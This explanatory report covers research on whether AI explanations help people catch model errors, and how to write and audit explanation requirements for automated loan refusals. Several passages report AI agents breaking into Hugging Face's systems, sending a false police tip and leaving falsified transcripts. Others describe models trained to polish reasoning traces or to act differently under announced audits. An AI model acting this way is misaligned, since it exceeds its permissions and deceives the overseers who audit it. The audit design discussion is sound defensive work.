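Without explanations, over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%. With explanations, over-reliance rises to 75% and under-reliance falls to 5%. The officers' final decisions are right in 80 cases without explanations and 81 with them. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its explanations improved accuracy, although they made the officers worse at catching the model's mistakes. The model alone is right in 80 cases, so the officers improve on it by at most one case.

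### Highlighted words and heatmaps

Real experiments have found the same pattern. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answer 20 questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. The AI was roughly as accurate as an average person, so each had a chance to correct the other. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

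On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations for the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

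Professional training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. About half saw only a model's predictions, and the rest also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The researchers deliberately biased some models. One, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

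| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Yet clinicians who saw them did only about two points better than those who saw the biased predictions alone. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, but it can't rule out that they prevent more than half of the damage.

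### Thinking before seeing the advice

People may accept wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its advice with an explanation. In three others, they had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

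| | Advice shown at once | Designs that prompt thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice about the ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Prompting people to think reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, this implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Even with the prompts, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than they would have done alone. Participants also tended to perform worse with the designs they trusted and liked more, so a satisfaction survey could lead a designer to choose the wrong one.

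### Making an answer easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer. In five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied this effort using mazes. An AI suggested which exit to take, and the explanation highlighted the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

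The highlighted path didn't clearly reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people's answers more accurate. Finding a route through a maze that size takes a long time, but following a highlighted line is quick. When people got the same path as a written list of directions ("left, left, up"), they over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

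The lists of directions contained everything people needed to catch the mistake, but using them took too much effort. A loan officer given a 20-page reasoning trace may have the same problem. The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because every explanation of a wrong answer exposed the error, which a language model's explanation may not do.

### Why a person and an AI can do worse together

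*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments to compare people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did worse on average, by about a quarter of the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07). They tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

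*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues this work, using AI agents to find new experiments and add their results. Its estimate is −0.35 (range −0.52 to −0.18). Because the ranges overlap, this doesn't establish that combinations have got worse, but it shows no sign of improvement. Both analyses cover many kinds of assistance, not only explanations, and a combination that performs worse than the AI alone may still perform better than a person alone.

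These results also make some apparent successes harder to interpret. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Researchers have to report over-reliance separately to show whether an explanation helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now cite sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with sources in a study of 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The table shows the percentage of their final answers that were right.

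| What people saw | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had two possible answers, so people who were wrong when the chatbot was wrong had followed its advice. This over-reliance occurred in 78.2% of answers to questions the chatbot got wrong when people saw only its answer, 82.8% when they also saw an explanation and 68.2% when they saw sources. Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

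Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. If that share is *a*, the two designs give equal accuracy when

73.4a + 31.8(1 − a) = 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

which gives a value of *a* near 57%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. They would do better still by accepting every answer. This calculation assumes that people treat a reliable chatbot the same way as the one in the experiment, which they might not.

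Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, which could explain some of the difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result doesn't apply to invented or irrelevant citations.

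Contradictions in an explanation can help too, if people notice them. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the chatbot was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

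### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't easily solve a problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five designs had 25 participants.

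| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their figures are more favourable to traces, since people who saw one accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The advantage of arguing both sides is also uncertain. Seeing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so chance could easily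 produce a gap of that size.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to the explanations' value. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 had worked. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, and they judged 55.8% of those answers correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

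*LLM4Trust* (2026) reported a more encouraging result from a much smaller experiment. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if most of the model's answers were right, the explanations could have produced the same result just by making people agree with the model more often.

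### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence score takes less time to read than an explanation. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI did alone. However, nobody saw the recommendation without the confidence score, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but didn't improve their decisions. This can happen even if the scores are well calibrated, because they don't show which answers are wrong. A reader who has information the system lacks may be able to spot the wrong ones, but otherwise the score is mainly useful for deciding which answers to check more closely.

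### Explanations that let readers verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes, as a general account of these mixed results, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A quotation from a trusted encyclopedia can establish where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't establish that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

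In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and note whether people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with explanations did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification. In the 24 tasks where it did not, explanations never clearly produced such a gain. People with explanations did beat both in three of those 24, but people who used the AI without explanations did as well. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known.

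The model that checks incomes can point to the relevant line of a bank statement, and an officer can compare the figures in seconds. Stated reasons may also help an officer catch a wrong debt figure. They won't do much to show whether the 31% estimate is right, because nothing in the file can confirm it.

Several results don't fit the simplest version of the account:

- **Smaller mazes.** The highlighted path let people verify the answer, but it didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. Fok and Weld can accommodate this, since they also argue that an explanation has to make checking substantially easier.
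- **Biased X-ray models.** An explanation can also help by revealing an obvious flaw, and Fok and Weld give the example of a cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung. The heatmaps of bone density gave clinicians a similar clue, with no clear benefit. Sarah Jabbour, who led that study, points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.
- **Unopened sources.** When the chatbot was wrong, people who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people without sources. The difference is small, but verification can't explain it.
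- **Reasoning traces.** Among people who said they couldn't solve an exam problem, those with a trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly and those with only the answer 46.7%. It seems unlikely that many of them had verified the solution.

Making answers easy to verify is still the best-supported way to help someone decide whether to accept them. It isn't guaranteed to work, and other kinds of explanation may sometimes help.

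The account also applies only to that decision. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone verify the answer. That may be true for the officer checking an income, but the refused applicant needs the reasons that actually led to the refusal. Without them, she may challenge the wrong thing.

### Harm from poor explanations

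A poor explanation can be worse than none. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how explanations could harm people in different ways if they are unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, too revealing, or cherry-picked.

In one example, a model predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending, but the explanation lists his unstable employment and criminal record as the most important features. The judge reacts to the list by throwing out a plea agreement. In another, the explanation causes under-reliance on the model. A credit officer receives SHAP values for 20 features, can't interpret them, and so ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

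Explanations can also reveal too much. A card company that tells customers it flagged a payment for being a round amount teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts. Repeated explanations of a medical prediction could let someone identify a patient and infer a genetic condition. A company can also mislead people without stating anything false, as when a carmaker blames bad roads for a crash and doesn't mention that the brakes responded late.

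Finally, explanations can waste money. At one cent each, explaining 100 million card transactions a day would cost $1 million daily, mostly to tell customers why the company had not flagged their payments. Martens and colleagues don't estimate how common these harms are, but they call for research to measure them.

### Choices for the designer

**What to show first.** When a wrong decision would be serious, the lender can ask officers to record their own view before seeing the model's estimate. This takes longer and may make them reject some good advice, so it best suits files near the 25% limit. For the income check, the screen can show the bank statement before the model's judgement. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may discourage people from opening them.

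The maze experiments support showing a short explanation that someone can check quickly, with the rest available on request. For the income check, one highlighted line is better than a page of prose. If the file contains strong evidence against the model's answer, the officer should see that too. The benefit of presenting both sides isn't yet certain, but one-sided arguments have repeatedly made people accept more wrong advice. If officers need the full trace, a diagram may be easier to follow than raw text. *ReTrace* (2025), for example, presents the model's reasoning as an interactive timeline.

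The officer, the applicant and the developer need different information about a refusal. The officer needs evidence for checking the facts and any warning that applies to this kind of applicant. The applicant needs faithful reasons in ordinary language and the facts she can correct. SHAP values are best shown only to the developer.

After release, the lender should track over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because accuracy and satisfaction can both rise while officers catch fewer mistakes. It should also leave explanations off a random set of files for comparison. It can get the correct answers for the income check by fully checking a sample of files.

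Default estimates are harder, because luck affects the outcome. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same prediction, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcomes, accepting the prediction was right once and wrong once, although the decisions were identical. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI.

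The lender can test officers for over-reliance using cases where it already knows the model's weakness. In its past loans, only about 10% of self-employed borrowers with seasonal income defaulted when the model scored them near 31%. The lender can show officers some of these old files and count how many they refuse because of the score. Each such refusal is over-reliance, even if the borrower later defaulted.

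The test also needs enough cases. Chance could easily explain the difference between 60% and 75% over-reliance with 20 wrong judgements in each group, as in the table of loan officers' decisions, but would be a very unlikely explanation with 200 in each group.

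## Writing an explanation requirement and auditing it

If a rule only told lenders to explain their decisions, a lender could comply by sending every refused applicant the same vague sentences. An enforceable requirement has to specify who must explain what to whom, and give outsiders some way to discover that an explanation is false.

### Who owes the explanation, and to whom

The lender should have to explain the decision to the applicant even if it rents the model from another company. The lender set the 25% limit, holds her file and can reverse the decision, while the developer may not know she exists. But the lender can't explain a model it can't examine. The developer should therefore have to give the lender a list of known failure modes, notice of each new version, and enough access to rerun old applications.

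This division also keeps costs down. The developer can test for general weaknesses once for all its customers, but only the lender has the loan records that show how the model performs on its own applicants. A small lender that can't afford this work could share it with other lenders that use the same model.

A written list of failure modes also matters if someone sues. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, warns that developers may claim a harm was unforeseeable because their system caused it in a novel or obscure way, and rejects that defence. A developer would struggle to make that claim about a failure it had listed in its own documents. This gives developers a reason to list nothing, so the requirement should also penalise them for leaving out a failure mode they knew about.

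The applicant needs reasons she can use in an appeal, and an auditor needs a way to test them. Rane (2025), in *AI's growing due process problem*, points out that due process in American law includes a right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them openly. According to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, engineering priorities usually come first, so if the rule requires only "an explanation", applicants may get whatever the developers already used for debugging.

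### What triggers the duty

The duty to explain should apply to any refusal, or offer on worse terms, that the system's output contributed to. It should cover refusals that an employee approved, as the EU's Consumer Credit Directive does. The explanation should come with the refusal, because an applicant who doesn't know a model was involved won't think to ask for one.

Cost is a reason to exclude trivial predictions. Suppose checking one explanation means running six altered versions of the file ten times each, at one cent per run. Each refusal would then cost 60 cents to check, and 100,000 refusals would cost $60,000. A lender can probably afford this, but a website that makes millions of film recommendations a day can't.

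A legislature could also delay the expensive parts of a duty until they become cheap. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, proposes an "automatability trigger", which delays a regulation until AI has made compliance affordable. In its example, a rule on exporting risky models takes effect after an official determines that a tool can identify such models with error rates of at most 1% and at a cost of at most $10,000 per model. LawAI concedes that an official who opposed the rule could delay this determination.

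A 1% standard for tests of faithfulness could postpone the duty for years, since many existing measures do little better than guessing. A lender can already state its main factors and rerun a file with one fact changed, so the standard shouldn't delay those duties.

### A specimen letter for the refused loan

The table sets out what the lender might send our applicant. The figures are invented and match those used for her earlier.

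| Item | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Our model estimated a 31% chance that you would not repay. We refuse applications above 25%. |
| Main factors | Your debt payments are 1,260 a month, which is 42% of your income. You made two late payments in the past year. |
| Change that would reverse the decision | With debt payments of 1,140 a month (38% of your income) and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 24% and we would have approved the loan. |
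| Calibrated range | Of 140 comparable past borrowers with scores near yours, 38 (27%) defaulted. The true rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 35%, so it may be below our limit. A second loan officer has reviewed your file. |
| Known weak spots | The model overestimates the risk for self-employed people with seasonal income. Our records show that you are an employee. Please tell us if that is wrong. |
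| Test of these reasons | With typical debt payments, the model's estimate for you fell to 22%. With no late payments, it fell to 20%. Changing your postcode moved it by less than one point. An outside auditor checked 59 randomly chosen refusals by this version of the model and found no false reasons. |
| How to challenge the decision | The name of the team that reviews refusals, and the deadline. |

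The second and third rows would help the applicant find and correct an error such as the one about the paid-off car loan. According to the lender's records, the warning about self-employed people doesn't apply to her, but she is the person most likely to notice a mistake in those records.

The test row is the least familiar part. If changing her postcode had lowered the estimate to 22%, the lender would have had to list the postcode as a main factor. The lender would then have known about possible discrimination before she did.

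### What counts as a false reason

An auditor can't tell whether a letter is faithful by reading it, so the requirement has to define failure as something she can test. One workable definition is that a letter fails in either of two cases:

- Changing a factor that the letter names barely moves the estimate.
- Changing a factor that the letter omits reverses the decision.

The lender and the auditor should agree beforehand on how far the estimate must move to count, which factors to change, and how many times to run each version, because the estimate also varies by chance. They should test the final letter as well as the trace, since an influence often appears in one but not the other. Even then, they can use the definition to identify only factors that somebody thinks to change.

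### When nobody can tell why a system acted

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability if nobody can monitor it, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. They wrote in November 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, and Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department.

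The loan case shows why courts might need a readable record. Suppose the lender's model refuses people from one district. A manager may have told it to, the developer's training may have taught it to, or somebody may have planted an instruction in the files it reads. The refusals would look the same in each case, but a different party would be at fault. In their *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe understanding an AI agent's rationale as critical for attributing liability and contesting its decisions.

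Both authors also support the wider project in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) to design AI agents that obey human laws. A government that required agents to be designed this way would need a way to determine whether an agent was law-abiding enough.

The law can sometimes hold someone liable without knowing the reasons for an action. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm its employees cause at work. Some participants in the workshop thought similar rules could give companies enough incentive to control their AI agents. Others were sceptical, partly because insured companies have less to lose unless insurers can price the risk accurately or reduce it. Human reasoning is often hidden too, and the *Proceedings* note that judges' opinions often intentionally omit some of the reasoning behind them.

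O'Keefe and Winter's position is therefore strongest when the legal question is about the reason for a decision. A court can order a bank to return missing money without knowing why its software lost it. But to decide whether a bank intentionally discriminated, or whether its letter gave the principal reasons for a refusal, the court has to know what drove the decision. A trace may not show this accurately, so the court would also need test results.

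### How long to keep raw traces

People who write requirements often neglect evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers of the most advanced models report certain safety incidents. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but the laws don't specify what evidence the developers must keep.

The lender should keep a refused applicant's trace for as long as the applicant can legally challenge the decision, and longer if they do. For approved loans, keeping a random sample of traces until the next audit should be enough. Storage costs very little, since a trace of 5,000 tokens takes up about 20 kilobytes and 100,000 of them would take up about two gigabytes.

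Privacy is a better reason to delete traces. They can contain a person's income and debts, and guesses about her health or family. The more traces the lender keeps, the more harm a leak can do. The lender should encrypt them, limit who can open them, and delete them on a fixed date. LawAI reports that a US government panel listed the auditing of AI models with sensitive information among 13 privacy challenges.

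To make a test repeatable, the lender has to keep the trace, the exact application, the model's version and settings, and anything the model retrieved from a database. The developer has to keep the old model available, or at least let an auditor run it. A separate program should save the trace as the model writes it, so that neither the model nor an employee can edit it later. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

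### Who may read the traces

Developers often show users only a summary of the trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) calls this a fundamental decision about whether users and outside auditors can interpret the system, not just a technical one. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the full traces, because a competitor could train its own model on published ones. This justifies withholding them from the public, but not from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reads them on the developer's computers.

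| Reader | Access | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The letter and her own data, plus relevant parts of the trace if she appeals | The full trace may be long, and may reveal how to game the model |
| Loan officer | The evidence and warnings for the file | The officer has little time to check each file |
| Auditor | Raw traces for a random sample, and the ability to rerun the model | Copying could expose personal data or help a competitor |
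| Court or regulator | Everything about a disputed decision | The dispute concerns only that decision |

The auditor should also compare the summaries with the raw traces and count how often a summary leaves out something that changed the answer. A lender that rents its model may never receive the raw traces, so it needs a contract that gives its auditor access to them.

Penalising every trace that contains improper reasoning would encourage developers to train models to write cleaner traces, which can hide the problem without fixing it. The requirement should instead penalise false letters and unlawful decisions. A lender that finds an improper reason in a trace and corrects the decision should be better off than one that never checks its traces.

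### How many letters to check

The auditor should draw letters at random from all the refusals the lender has sent. The formula for random tests of a program, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that *n* letters include no false ones if a share *p* of all the letters are false. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, this is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A sample of 59 letters with no false ones would therefore be unlikely if 5% or more of all the letters were false, so an auditor who finds such a sample can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 letters, the chance of finding no false ones at a 5% rate would be 0.051, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

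Suppose she finds 3 false letters among 100. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer false letters only 5% of the time:

Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The answer is about 7.6%, so she can't certify that the rate is below 5%, even though only 3% of the sample failed. She needs a larger sample to allow for some failures.

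| False letters found | Smallest sample that shows a rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The smallest sample takes little work to check but often fails careful lenders. A lender with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 30% chance of passing the 59-letter test, compared with 63% for a test that allows up to 3 failures in 153 letters. The auditor has to choose the test before she sees any results. If a lender with a 5% failure rate could keep ordering new samples of 59, it would have an even chance of getting one with no failures within 14 attempts.

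The rule must also assign the burden of proof to either the lender or the regulator. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites work that compares auditing with statistical hypothesis testing, including its burden of proof. In a sample of 100 letters, the lender can show that its failure rate is below 5% only if at most one letter is false. A regulator can show that the rate is above 5% only if at least ten are. Two to nine false letters prove neither, and it seems fair to make the lender bear that uncertainty because it controls the system.

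A clean result can also hide a problem in a small group. If a tenth of refused applicants are self-employed, a sample of 59 letters will include about six of theirs. If none of those six fails, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is still about 39%, so the auditor should sample 59 letters from each group she wants to vouch for. Her test may also miss some false letters. If it detects only half of them, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the true rate is below about 10%.

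### Boilerplate reasons

The simplest way to evade the duty is to send everyone the same plausible reasons. Repeated reasons alone don't prove evasion, because many refused applicants have large debts. The auditor can instead choose pairs of refused applicants with clearly different finances, remove the names and figures from their letters, and ask a reader to match each letter to its file. A reader who guessed would match half the pairs correctly on average, and would get 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3% of the time. If readers do no better than guessing, the letters contain little information specific to each applicant.

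Old test results are another form of boilerplate. LawAI notes that regulated companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data. An auditor can catch some of this by checking whether the lender's tests of its reasons predate the current version of the model.

### Fairwashing

A lender may also choose explanations that make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed on real-world data that this is feasible. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that closely reproduce an opaque model's decisions but look fairer. For instance, if the lender's model treated one district badly, the lender might find a short list of rules about income and debt that agreed with the model on 95% of applications, and quote those rules in its letters.

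Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such rules can also justify later decisions that nobody considered when choosing the rules. The same explanation may even work for a different opaque model. They propose measuring the risk by finding how unfair the model looks under each explanation that matches it closely. If the apparent gap between two groups ranges from 2 to 20 percentage points across these explanations, a dishonest lender can present the one that shows a gap of 2.

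The cases in which the rules and the model disagree can reveal problems. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 applications, and 40 of those are from people in one district whom the model refused but the rules would have approved. The rules fail to explain the refusals that an auditor should worry about. But this check won't catch everything. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even if everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards instead of inspecting the model directly.

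Counterfactual explanations offer an easier method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) imagines a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, but not that she would have got it if she had belonged to that group. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that when several counterfactuals are available, it is often possible to choose one that avoids sensitive attributes. The requirement can limit this by making the lender register its measure of distance in advance and always report the smallest change by that measure, so that an auditor can repeat the search.

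A company can also train many models and present the one that suits it, which *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls "soft" manipulation. In "hard" manipulation, the developer edits a trained model's parameters. An auditor who can only query the model will miss these edits, but one who has the training data and code can find them. Soft manipulation is harder to catch because retraining the chosen model with the same code and data gives the same result. To detect it, the auditor needs the data, the code and a preregistered plan for how the developer would search for a model.

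### Polished traces and predictable tests

Developers can train a model to write traces that please an auditor. One sign of this is a difference between the traces it writes during an announced audit and those saved during ordinary work. If an underwriter's opinion affects both sets of decisions equally, but 90% of the audit traces mention it and only 40% of the ordinary ones do, the audit has measured behaviour specific to audits. If the training has made the ordinary traces look good too, this comparison won't reveal it. The auditor then needs the training records, to see whether any reward depended on the traces, and tests of whether the answers depend on the written steps.

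Predictable tests have the same weakness, because a developer can train the model to pass them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can manipulate audits that are announced or easy to detect. The paper proposes a way for auditors to disguise their queries, and proves that a company would then have to falsify far more responses to hide unfair treatment, which makes the auditor more likely to catch it. The method requires no change to the model.

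A lender's auditor can apply the same idea by altering copies of old applications and mixing them with new ones. She should keep the list of altered facts secret and replace it after each audit. She also needs legal permission to use the old applications, and the lender has to make sure no altered copy leads to a real loan or appears on anyone's credit record.

The requirement should treat concealed selection as a separate violation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* observes that fabricating results can bring severe penalties, while a developer can describe editing a model as "post-processing" and selecting one as "model search". If an audit finds false reasons, a fine alone won't help the people who received them, so the lender should also have to find the other refusals affected by the same fault, decide them again and send corrected letters.
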